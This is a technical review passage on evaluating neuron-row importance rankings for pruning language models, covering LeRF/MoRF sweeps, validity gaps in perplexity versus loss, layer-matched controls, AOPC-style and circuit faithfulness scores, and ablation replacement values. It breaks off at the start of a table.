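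Besides perplexity on WikiText-2, Eswar and colleagues measured accuracy on eight standard tasks after LeRF removal. Four tasks have four answer choices, three have two, and the eighth, LAMBADA, requires the model to supply the last word of a passage. Random guessing would average about 31% across the eight tasks.

### Results with 30% of the rows removed

For Llama-3.1-8B the figures are:

| Selector | LeRF perplexity | MoRF perplexity | Accuracy after LeRF |
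|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1% |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8% |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% |
| MeanActivation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2% |
| IG | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3% |
| Rank average | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2% |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. With random order and the three low-compute statistics, perplexity rises above that level even when the lowest-ranked rows are removed. With IG and the rank average, the model is badly damaged but still predicts text to some degree.

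The MoRF column is much less useful, because removing the top 30% of rows in any list, even a random one, destroys the model. Removing 5% distinguishes the methods better. Perplexity then reaches 101 in random order, 21,800 with Magnitude, 38,100 with Wanda, and over 600,000 with each of the other four. So MeanActivation finds the rows the model needs most about as quickly as IG does, but it is much worse at finding rows the model doesn't need. Removing the 5% it ranks lowest raises perplexity to 4,175, compared with 13.3 for IG and 5,647 for random order. Jantsch and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked hidden units by activation size.

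The pruned models look worse by accuracy than by perplexity. Pruning by the rank average keeps little more than a fifth of the intact model's accuracy above guessing. Pruning by LRP leaves perplexity about 900 times lower than pruning in random order, but accuracy is at guessing level. On LAMBADA, the intact model supplies the right word 76.6% of the time. Under IG, this falls to 58.6% with 10% of the rows removed, 33.0% with 20% and 5.6% with 30%. The rows IG ranks lowest are dispensable only in a relative sense, since removing even 10% of rows lowers average accuracy by 4 to 9 points, depending on the model.

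### The other four models

| Model | Intact | Best of Random and the cheap statistics | LRP | IG | Rank average | Accuracy, intact → rank average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 | 53.3% → 30.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 48,289 | 599 | 993 | 120 | 61.4% → 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 | 67.1% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 65,900 | 724 | 229 | 187 | 64.9% → 34.8% |
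| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 316,743 | 514 | 135 | 141 | 69.2% → 50.3% |

The first five columns show LeRF perplexities at 30%. The audit's most solid result is that LRP, IG and their average beat every other selector in every model. The narrowest margin, between IG and Magnitude on Llama-3.2-3B, is a factor of nearly 50. On the 1B model, however, this advantage doesn't help on the tasks, because by 30% accuracy has already fallen to guessing level with all seven selectors.

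LRP does better than IG on the two small Llama models but worse on the three larger models. The rank average comes first in four models, but on Llama-3.2-3B its perplexity rises sharply and then falls as more rows are removed, which the 30% figure alone does not show. Perplexity is 16 after 5% of the rows are removed, 257 after 10%, 323 after 15%, and 75 after 25%. Some rows near the bottom of that ranking must matter a good deal, and removing further rows partly undid the damage.

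On Gemma-3-12B, Wanda and MeanActivation, which take little compute, do best at first. Removing the lowest 10% of rows by either ranking changes neither perplexity nor average accuracy, whereas removing IG's lowest 10% raises perplexity from 19 to 57 and lowers accuracy by 4 points. Both rankings do far worse when more rows are removed, and Wanda's perplexity reaches 15,100 at 15%. Eswar and colleagues take the early results as a sign that the rows these two rankings place lowest really are unimportant. Another possible explanation is that some of those rows process images, which Gemma-3-12B also accepts. The paper counts 499 weight matrices in the model, where 38 blocks of seven matrices would give 266. If some of the extra rows process images, they do nothing on text, and Wanda and MeanActivation would rank them last. This would not explain why LRP and IG don't also rank them last.

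Eswar and colleagues also report that Wanda inverts the order of importance on two of the five models, meaning that removing the 30% of rows it ranks highest does less damage than removing the 30% it ranks lowest. This claim looks weak. On Qwen3-8B the inversion appears at only one of the 18 removal levels, 30%. On Llama-3.2-3B it appears at seven levels, but at all seven, removing rows in either order has already wrecked the model. At 5 to 20%, where the two orders are easier to compare, removing Wanda's top rows does more damage than removing its bottom rows in both models.

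### Reproducible rankings that fail the sweep

A common way to check a ranking is to recompute it from different data and compare the results. Eswar and colleagues scored the rows of Llama-3.1-8B with 8 passages and with 128, and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. They also measured the overlap between the two sets of lowest-ranked rows by dividing the number of rows in both sets by the number in at least one.

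| Selector | Rank correlation | Overlap of lowest 30% | LeRF perplexity at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| MeanActivation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Rank average | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.63 | 830 |

The two most reproducible rankings fail worst. Reproducibility shows that a score has little random error, but it doesn't reveal constant error. Sorting the rows alphabetically by name, for example, would give a perfectly reproducible but useless ranking. Wanda's score is reproducible because the weights are fixed and the calibration text is used only to estimate the typical size of each input, which takes a handful of passages.

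A ranking can be both stable and effective, so instability is not necessarily a good sign. Of the two attribution methods, IG is more stable than LRP and does better in the sweep, both on this model and on Qwen3-8B. Wanda's original form was also stable and effective in a test from the paper that introduced it. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) removed half the individual weights of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama, using five different calibration samples. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.25, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across the samples.

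With Wanda, LeRF perplexity at 30% removal rises from 197,000 with 8 calibration passages to 360,000 with 128. Eswar and colleagues argue from this that extra calibration data pushes Wanda's scores away from causal relevance. But the rise is probably just the erratic behaviour of a model that no longer works, since at 10, 20 and 50% removal, perplexity on the same model falls as the calibration set grows.

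The attribution rankings depend more on the calibration text. When Eswar and colleagues calibrated on C4, which is general web text, and still tested on WikiText-2, IG's perplexity at 30% rose from 98 to 206, the rank average's rose from 66 to 85, and LRP's fell from 830 to 732. Part of IG's lead over LRP on this model therefore comes from calibrating and testing on the same kind of text, but most of the lead remains with C4 calibration.

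Even a reproducible attribution ranking may put individual rows in the wrong order. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed single MLP hidden units from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured the change in loss directly. The typical effect was too small to measure. Rankings from two halves of the calibration data had a correlation of 0.06 for single units and 0.78 for groups of 100. If single rows behave the same way, nobody can check IG's order row by row, and the sweep tests only whether very large groups are in the right order.

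### Averages, intersections and vetoes

In the appendix, Eswar and colleagues investigate why averaging LRP and IG helps by comparing several alternatives on the two 8-billion-parameter models. In one, they keep LRP's ranks and shuffle IG's at random before averaging. In another, they remove only rows in the bottom 30% of both lists. In the "veto" variants, they remove only rows that one method puts in its bottom 30% and the other does not.

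| Rows removed | Approximate share | LeRF perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | LeRF perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank average of LRP and IG | 30% | 66 | 187 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled IG ranks | 30% | 119 | 276 |
| Bottom 30% of both lists | 20% | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Bottom 30% of LRP only | 10% | 28.0 | 63.1 |
| Bottom 30% of IG only | 10% | 28.3 | 41.7 |

Surprisingly, averaging LRP's ranks with shuffled IG ranks, which are pure noise, lowers the Llama model's result from 830 to 119. Using the real IG ranks lowers it only a little further, to 66. Measured in loss, the shuffled ranks produce about three quarters of the improvement over LRP alone that the real ones do, and the proportion is similar on Qwen3-8B. LRP's lowest ranks must include rows that the model needs, and averaging with noise keeps many of them from being removed.

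From the veto results, Eswar and colleagues conclude that rows on which the two methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than rows on which they agree, since perplexity is 28 after removing LRP's exclusive picks and 66 after removing the rank average's picks. The comparison seems unfair because the two sets appear to differ in size. The paper's table gives no row counts, but the definitions and the reported overlap between the lists imply that LRP's exclusive picks are about 10% of the rows, unless the experimenters topped the sets up to 30%. Removing these picks gives a perplexity of 28 on the Llama model and 63 on Qwen3-8B, while removing 10% of the rows by rank average gives 16 and 29, so the disputed rows are worse to remove at equal size. The paper also cites higher MoRF perplexities for LRP's exclusive picks, but both models in that comparison are already destroyed.

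The figure for the intersection is hard to reconcile with the main sweep. According to the paper, at least 5.2% of all rows of the Llama model lie in the bottom 10% of both lists, so the lowest 5% by rank average all belong to the intersection. Removing that 5% raises perplexity from 10.6 to 12.6, yet removing the whole intersection, about four times as many rows, gives 10.7. Removing the extra rows might have cancelled the damage from removing the first 5%, but it seems at least as likely that the experimenters built the two sets in slightly different ways.

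### Choosing layers and choosing rows

A global list determines both how many rows each layer loses and which ones. Eswar and colleagues separate these two effects with a layer-matched control, which removes as many rows from each layer as LRP or IG does but picks them at random. "Layer" here probably means a single weight matrix, since they count 224 layers in a model of 32 blocks. If so, the control also preserves how a method's removals are split between, say, gate rows and down rows.

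For LRP on Llama-3.1-8B, the random picks do better than LRP's own, with a LeRF perplexity of 459 against 830. For IG they do much worse, 1,301 against 98. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the steps are easier to compare as losses:

| Rows removed (30%) | LRP, Llama | IG, Llama | LRP, Qwen | IG, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows from anywhere | 13.5 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
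| Random rows, same number per layer as the method | 6.1 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| The method's own rows | 6.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| None (intact model) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

On both models, LRP's advantage over random order comes entirely from how it spreads removals across layers. Its choice of rows within a layer adds nothing, and on the Llama model it seems to do harm. LRP's perplexity on that model ranged from 782 to 1,092 across the five calibration sizes, so the control's 459 is well outside LRP's usual variation, although the control is also noisy. On Qwen3-8B, the difference between LRP and the control is too small to be meaningful.

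IG chooses rows well, giving a perplexity 13 times lower than random rows from the same layers on Llama-3.1-8B and 14 times lower on Qwen3-8B. But 70 to 75% of its total improvement in loss comes from its choice of layers. The share is still about 60 to 65% if the random arm's loss is capped at that of uniform guessing. Eswar and colleagues say the controls rule out depth allocation as the explanation for the rank average's success, which is fair because its perplexity of 66 easily beats both controls. The controls don't rule out that explanation for LRP alone, although LRP's rows do beat layer-matched ones in the refusal half of the paper, where the target is one behaviour instead of general text.

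Layers may also explain much of why magnitude and Wanda perform poorly. Their scores grow toward the output end of the model, so their lowest-ranked rows are disproportionately in earlier layers, where LRP and IG find most of the importance. On Llama-3.1-8B, IG's and Wanda's scores have a correlation of −0.58. Reversing Wanda's ranking wouldn't fix the problem, though, because removing its top 30% also destroys the model.

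A diagnostic on Llama-3.2-1B supports the same conclusion. Eswar and colleagues divided each selector's lowest 30% into groups and flagged as dangerous those associated with more than twice the normal perplexity. Wanda had 4 dangerous groups out of 32, containing 46,800 rows, or 41% of everything it removed. IG had none. The group count matches the model's 16 attention layers plus 16 MLPs. If those are the groups, Wanda removed an average of 11,700 rows from each of the four dangerous ones. A whole attention layer has 5,120 rows, and a whole MLP has 18,432.

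Wanda's scores were not meant for this use. As *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes the method, it removes the weakest weights within each output neuron separately, so it never compares rows, either within a layer or across layers. The row version adds up the scores over a row's inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a down row has 14,336 inputs and a gate row has 4,096, so with weights and inputs of equal magnitude, the down row would score 3.5 times higher just because it has more inputs.

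Other work allows for differences in score size between parts of a model. *MuCRASP* (2026), a study of pruning for models that reason about images and text, used a structured version of Wanda from FLAP, an earlier method that standardises its importance scores before deciding how much to cut from each part of the model. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces the causes of language models' errors, prunes its attribution graphs separately for each pair of layers and describes a single global threshold as most appropriate when scores are of comparable size across layers. The audit has no corresponding test for the low-compute statistics. Standardising Wanda's scores by layer, or letting Wanda choose rows within IG's layer counts, would show how much of the thousandfold gap is due to pooling.

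Experiments that remove the same share of every layer offer some evidence. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) ranked neurons within each layer, and attribution scores still beat the other rankings in most cases, so they can carry information about which neurons in a layer to keep. But when Hatefi and colleagues removed half the weights in each row, Wanda and LRP performed about equally well. The importance of layer choice may also vary between models. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critical attention heads sit in a narrow band of layers in Llama-3 but are spread more evenly in Mistral. The audit's layer-matched controls for general text cover only one Llama model and one Qwen model.

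### Evidence from other groups

The audit is a preprint, and no other group appears to have repeated it. The closest later test is Mishra's, which removed attention heads instead of rows. It covered four models from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, two of which had been trained further on the output of a reasoning model. Mishra scored each head by how much the loss rose when the head's output was replaced with its average output, then pruned the lowest-scoring heads and measured accuracy on grade-school math problems.

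The results agree with the audit about weight size. In the smaller reasoning model, removing 40 of 336 heads by the best causal ranking cut accuracy from 63% to about half that, whereas removing 40 by weight size cut it to 1.2%. Causal scores can also rank heads poorly. When Mishra scored heads by their effect on the final answer instead of on the reasoning before it, accuracy after the same number of removals was 28 and 32 points lower in the two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The reasoning already contains the answer, so repeating it is very easy, and the score gives almost no information about which heads matter.

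Mishra's results also suggest that perplexity, which the audit relies on, may not track accuracy. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the ranking by final answers gave about 20 points less accuracy than the ranking by reasoning, but a slightly lower loss on the reasoning text. This comparison is only suggestive, because it used three calibration samples and the accuracy gap had a standard deviation of 20 points across them. Eswar and colleagues ran each selector except Random only once at each setting. Variation between samples could not plausibly close a thousandfold gap in perplexity, but it could easily reorder LRP, IG and their average where they differ by a factor of two or less.

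## Turning two curves into one score

Seven selectors, each swept in two directions, give fourteen curves for every model. To say which selector is best, researchers usually reduce each pair of curves to a single number. The common choices are:

| Summary | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at one share | one curve at a chosen $k$ | every other share, and the other order |
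| Area under one curve | average damage in one order (AOPC is of this kind) | the other order |
| Area between the curves | average difference between the orders (as in ABPC) | where along the sweep the difference arises |
| Validity gap | difference between the orders at a chosen $k$ | every other share |

These summaries can rank methods differently on the same data. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows from Llama-3.2-3B gives a lower perplexity with LRP (599) than with IG (993). But IG has the lower perplexity at every measured share from 5% to 20%, and at 20% it gives 65.5 while LRP gives 261.

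Comparing areas doesn't reliably rank the methods either, because the result depends on the scale. In a recalculation from the published curves, average perplexity between 0 and 30% removal is 207 for IG and 189 for LRP, which favours LRP, but average loss over the same range is 4.18 for IG and 4.54 for LRP, which favours IG. On the perplexity scale, the last two points make up almost 90% of IG's area. Task accuracy also favours IG at 10% removal, where it is 52.6% for IG and 44.3% for LRP. By 30%, accuracy is at chance for both.

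### The validity gap in perplexity and in loss

Eswar and colleagues define the validity gap of a selector $S$ at share $k$ as

$$\text{Gap}(S,k) = \text{PPL}_{\text{MoRF}}(S,k) - \text{PPL}_{\text{LeRF}}(S,k)$$

A good ranking should have a large positive gap, while a random ranking should have a gap near zero because its top and bottom rows are both random samples.

Perplexity is an exponential, so the larger term, the MoRF perplexity, determines almost all of the gap. For LRP on Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, the gap is 8.32 million minus 830, or 8.32 million to three figures. If removing LRP's lowest rows had done as little damage as removing the rank average's, with a perplexity of 66 instead of 830, the gap would have grown by less than 0.01%.

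Subtracting losses instead gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities, so both arms count:

$$\text{MoRF}(k) - \text{LeRF}(k) = \ln \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{MoRF}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{LeRF}}}$$

The last two columns below are recalculations from the paper's perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B at 30%.

| Selector | Gap in perplexity | Gap in loss | Gap in loss, capped at blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
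| Random | −116,854 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 976,135 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wanda | 615,995 | 1.0 | 0 |
| MeanActivation | 790,875 | 1.9 | 0 |
| LRP | 8,320,000 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| IG | 1,400,000 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Rank average | 1,540,000 | 10.1 | 7.6 |

LRP has by far the largest gap in perplexity but the smallest of the three attribution rankings in loss. The rank average has a larger gap than IG on both scales. The problem is clearest for magnitude, whose gap in perplexity is 70% of IG's even though removing its lowest-ranked rows raises perplexity to over a million, compared with 98 for IG.

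Eswar and colleagues argue that the gap also cancels the general shock of zeroing so many rows, because the shock affects both arms equally. Even if it does, the shock cancels only when the gap is measured in loss. Suppose a ranking has losses of 4 (LeRF) and 6 (MoRF). The perplexities are about 55 and 403, a gap of about 349. A shock that adds 5 to both losses leaves their difference at 2 but raises the perplexity gap to about 51,771. Loss is therefore the better scale for reporting the gap.

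### Models that do worse than guessing

The last column caps each loss at 11.76, which corresponds to the blind-guessing perplexity of about 128,000. All seven MoRF perplexities at 30% are above that level. LRP's perplexity of 8.32 million means that the damaged model typically gives the correct token about 65 times less probability than a blind guess would. Such a model no longer makes useful predictions, and its exact perplexity depends mostly on how confident its wrong predictions are. The cap gives every MoRF arm the same loss, so the capped gap depends only on the LeRF arm.

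The MoRF curves are also erratic in this region. Here are the gaps for the same model at other shares, with perplexity in millions first and loss second, again recalculated:

| Selector | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.61 / 9.1 | 5.12 / 10.1 | 1.56 / 8.5 | 3.92 / 9.4 | 2.14 / 8.1 | 8.32 / 9.2 | 1.40 / 7.2 |
| IG | 0.65 / 10.8 | 1.08 / 11.0 | 2.14 / 11.3 | 1.58 / 10.6 | 0.89 / 9.6 | 1.40 / 9.6 | 1.82 / 9.2 |
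| Rank average | 3.26 / 12.5 | 2.22 / 11.8 | 2.18 / 11.5 | 4.80 / 12.0 | 0.98 / 10.0 | 1.54 / 10.1 | 0.69 / 8.9 |

By perplexity, the leading method changes four times, and LRP's large lead at 30% is gone at 35%. By loss, the rank average leads from 5% to 30%, and LRP is last throughout.

A log scale doesn't fix every problem. On Gemma-3-12B, LRP's MoRF perplexity is about 600 trillion with 5% of the rows removed and 2.4 million with 30% removed, so removing more of the rows LRP ranked most important lowered perplexity by a factor of 250 million. The gap in loss at 30% is 8.4 for LRP and 27.3 for IG, and most of that difference comes from how confident the two collapsed models are in their wrong predictions. On Llama-3.2-1B, the MoRF curves of several selectors reach $7.16 \times 10^{38}$, a ceiling set by numerical overflow. Eswar and colleagues advise reading such values only as a sign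 that the model has collapsed, but these values would make up almost all of the area under the raw curve from 0 to 90%.

Removing less would fix this. For MoRF, even the audit's first step of 5% is too large, because on Llama-3.1-8B it already drops the model below blind guessing under four of the seven rankings. Steps of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% would be more likely to show how early each ranking places the rows that matter. LeRF can go further, perhaps to 20%, because models pruned by the better rankings can still do some of the tasks at that point.

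### How much the random arms differ

The random selector gives a rough estimate of the noise because its LeRF and MoRF arms are two random draws of rows. At 5% removal on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity is 5,647 in one arm and 101 in the other. This is a loss gap of −4.0, even after averaging over three seeds. At the same removal level on Llama-3.2-1B, the gap is +2.7.

On Gemma-3-12B at 30%, the random gap in perplexity is minus 3.0 billion and LRP's gap is plus 2.4 million, so the noise is more than a thousand times larger than the result. Eswar and colleagues read the near-zero or negative random gaps as evidence that zeroing rows does not produce a positive gap by itself. The signs are consistent with that on four of the five models, but the random baseline varies by billions, which is too much for comparing gaps in the millions.

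Results for small shares are likely to be noisy because a few rows cause most of the damage, and a random 5% may miss them. Averaging perplexities across seeds can make this worse. If two seeds give a perplexity of 100 and the third gives 16,741, the mean is 5,647, whereas averaging the losses and converting back to perplexity gives about 550. One such seed could therefore explain the audit's figure if the audit averaged perplexities over its three seeds.

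Small shares therefore need several random seeds, with losses averaged and their spread reported. For the other selectors, the sweep can be repeated with different calibration samples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the random arms differ by 0.2 to 1.6 in loss at shares of 10 to 35%, while LRP, IG and the rank average are less than 1 apart at 30%. The results at 30% alone can't rank these three reliably. LRP's last place at all seven shares in the table is better evidence, though neighbouring points on a curve are far from independent because most of their removed rows are the same.

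Publishing the full curves, as Eswar and colleagues did, is also useful because readers can check whether a result holds at neighbouring shares and recalculate it on another scale.

### Comparing scores between models

Even a clean area is hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that a model's inner workings affect the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking can reach. In the earlier four-part example, with contributions of 5, 3, 2 and 0, the highest possible AOPC was 6.6 and the lowest was 3.4. For a second model with contributions of 4, 2, 2 and 2, the limits are 5.6 and 4.4. A ranking of the first model that swaps its two most important parts scores 6.2, so it looks better than a perfect ranking of the second model, which scores 5.6.

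Rescaling each score so that its model's lower limit becomes 0 and its upper limit becomes 1 fixes this. The flawed ranking gets $(6.2 - 3.4)/(6.6 - 3.4) = 0.875$ and the perfect one gets 1. *Normalized AOPC* proposes NAOPC, a normalised measure that keeps the order of methods within a model but makes scores comparable across models.

Its drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Four parts have only 24 possible orders, but the number grows factorially, so an exhaustive search over the orders of 1.4 million neuron rows is impossible. For component sweeps, it seems safer to compare selectors within one model and then check whether the same selector wins in the next. Eswar and colleagues sometimes compare scores across models as well. They call LRP's MoRF perplexity of $10^{11}$ on Llama-3.2-1B the strongest identification of necessary rows in the dataset. That perplexity is four orders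 of magnitude above the 8B model's, but the difference may reflect the models more than the rankings.

### Do the two orders agree?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this on image pixels in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They used one network, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector. In each image, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours.

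The methods ranked in opposite ways under the two orders. Under MoRF, gradient times input did best with mean colour, and SHAP, which approximates a fair division of the output among the features, did best with random colours. Under LeRF, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) did best, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last. So a map that ignores the network, such as the edge detector's, can score well if only LeRF is used.

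Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps give low scores to large patches of flat colour, and replacing those patches with the mean colour removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP also produce negative scores, so their LeRF sweeps start by removing the pixels that supposedly count against the class. This should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images and had little room to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, the same methods beat random order under LeRF.

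They also measured whether different images rank the methods in the same way, using Krippendorff's $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every image, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for MoRF with 100 pixels replaced by the mean colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose ranking was unusually consistent. The values for LeRF never exceeded 0.28.

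This is a serious problem for anyone deciding which heatmap to trust for a single image. It matters less for average scores, which had very narrow confidence intervals over the 10,000 images. A component sweep uses one ranking for a whole test set, so the equivalent check is whether selectors keep the same order across calibration samples and models. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network, so they present their results only as an illustration that these metrics can be unreliable.

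They found that, across images, the correlation between a method's MoRF and LeRF scores ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Both scores measure how far the output drops, and a large drop is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF. SHAP's strong positive correlation therefore means that it tends to do badly in one order on images where it does well in the other. This is probably because some images are easy to disrupt in any order. Subtracting the curves might be useful because it removes at least part of that effect.

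Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* XAI methods, use this difference, which is essentially ABPC, and call it symmetric relevance gain (SRG). They take the measure from Blücher and colleagues' work on separating pixel flipping from the choice of occlusion. They say that rankings of explanations based on either order alone are inconsistent when the occlusion changes, for example from a random colour to the mean colour, and that SRG is more reliable. Their experiments used only the mean colour, so they add no independent evidence for this claim.

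The area between the curves is more reliable, but it can still depend on how the pixels are occluded. *MambaLIFT*, a preprint (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), uses it to compare attribution methods on two sizes of the image model VMamba. On 1,000 held-out images, the paper's method scored significantly higher than its closest rival, MambaLRP, when the mean colour replaced the pixels. When the pixels were blurred instead, it was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger one, within a margin of 0.10.

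### Areas over circuit size

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, have developed their own summary scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) score circuit-finding methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by keeping the top-ranked part of the model and switching off the rest. They switch a component off by giving it the value it would have on a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with the names changed.

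Their measure of faithfulness compares a circuit $C$ with the full model $N$ and with the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which everything is off:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit (the model's raw output score) of the right answer to the original input minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual input. A circuit with $f = 0$ recovers none of the model's logit difference, and one with $f = 1$ recovers all of it.

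Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used faithfulness for two different purposes, so they defined two scores. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is 0 for circuits that behave exactly like the model, including its mistakes. In practice, both scores are computed by measuring $f$ at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% and joining the points with straight lines. Because the circuits keep the top-ranked components, both scores summarise a LeRF sweep, not a MoRF sweep.

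MIB measures a circuit's size by its connections rather than by its number of components. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing connections, and a single neuron counts as a corresponding fraction of them (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). This puts circuits made of different units on one scale, though the meaning of "10% of the model" is still a convention.

An example shows how far CPR and CMD can diverge. Suppose two methods produce circuits with these values of $f$:

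| Share kept | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.61 |

Method A nearly reproduces the model with a tenth of its connections, and it scores much better than Method B on CMD. Method B scores better on CPR because its value at 50% is 2.0, an overshoot like the one Jantsch and colleagues saw in their recovery curves.

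*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding components with strong negative effects, because the method will include them early, which lowers $f$ and raises CMD. This objection is fair for small circuits but has less force once a circuit also contains the components that counteract the negative ones, since $f$ should then return toward 1.

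Papers choose differently between the two scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization* puts its CMD results in an appendix, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its comparison on Llama 3.1. Neither score has a known best or worst value for a realistic network, so comparing either one between models has the same problem as comparing raw AOPC.

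*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of evaluation into a training objective. The method starts with equal scores for all components. At each training step, it draws a random budget $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, and blends the others toward their counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model still favours the original answer. Because the budget changes at every step, the method learns one ranking that should work at every budget.

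On MIB's secret test set, Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This means that, over much of the range, the partial model's logit difference in favour of the right answer is several times the full model's. Their training maximises the same logit difference that CPR measures, so the score is an impressive optimisation result but weak evidence that the circuits mirror the original model.

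Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a very large value of $f$ at one circuit size can hide failures at others. The area is also linear in $k$, so circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the model account for half of the range. A random order scores about 0.25 just because $f$ rises from 0 to 1 over that half.

They add a score called Compactness. It uses $A(k)$, the share of examples on which the circuit prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one, and averages it over the logarithm of circuit size:

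$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\ln k_n - \ln k_1} \sum_i \left(\ln k_{i+1} - \ln k_i\right) \frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

On MIB's ten circuit sizes, the range from 50% to 100% of the model then gets a tenth of the weight instead of half, and the range from 0.1% to 1% gets a third instead of less than a hundredth. Arora and colleagues also extend the benchmark to single MLP neurons, neurons combined with attention heads, and sparse-autoencoder features, and they add eight tasks on grammar and arithmetic.

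Matryoshka attribution has the highest CPR for every type of component. It leads less consistently on Compactness, where it falls slightly behind IG for some types. Drawing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead of IG on Compactness but lowers its CPR. Two older methods that learn which components to keep at one fixed size do well on CPR but have lower Compactness than a simple gradient score.

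In exchange, compactness loses some information about partial effects. If a component moves the model halfway toward the right answer, the logit difference reflects that movement, but compactness doesn't until the answer changes.

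## What replaces a removed component

Removing a component from a trained network means replacing its output, because later layers still need a number in that position. Zeroing a neuron row, for example, replaces the row's output with 0, which isn't necessarily neutral. If a neuron puts out values between 4 and 6 on every input, the later layers normally receive values near 5, and a 0 is as abnormal as a 10.

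*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in two Llama-2 models. In the 7B model, one layer's hidden state (the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens) for a short sentence contains about 40,000 activations, and up to four of them are very large. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The very large activations hardly change with the input. The researchers overwrote them only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five tasks.

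| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 / 68.95% | 4.88 / 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite / 36.75% | 5,729 / 37.50% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 / 68.94% | 4.88 / 71.92% |

Massive activations would seem to be the most important numbers in the model if an experimenter zeroed them, but irrelevant if the experimenter replaced them with their averages. The model depends on their constant value, but that value carries almost no information about the particular input, so Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, which a layer adds regardless of its input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that tokens with massive activations keep very similar hidden states across layers, even when the inputs are diverse.

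### Five replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the common options into one notation. Let $A(x)$ be the component's normal value on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the component has the value $a$ instead. The methods differ only in $a$:

| Method | Replacement value $a$ | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
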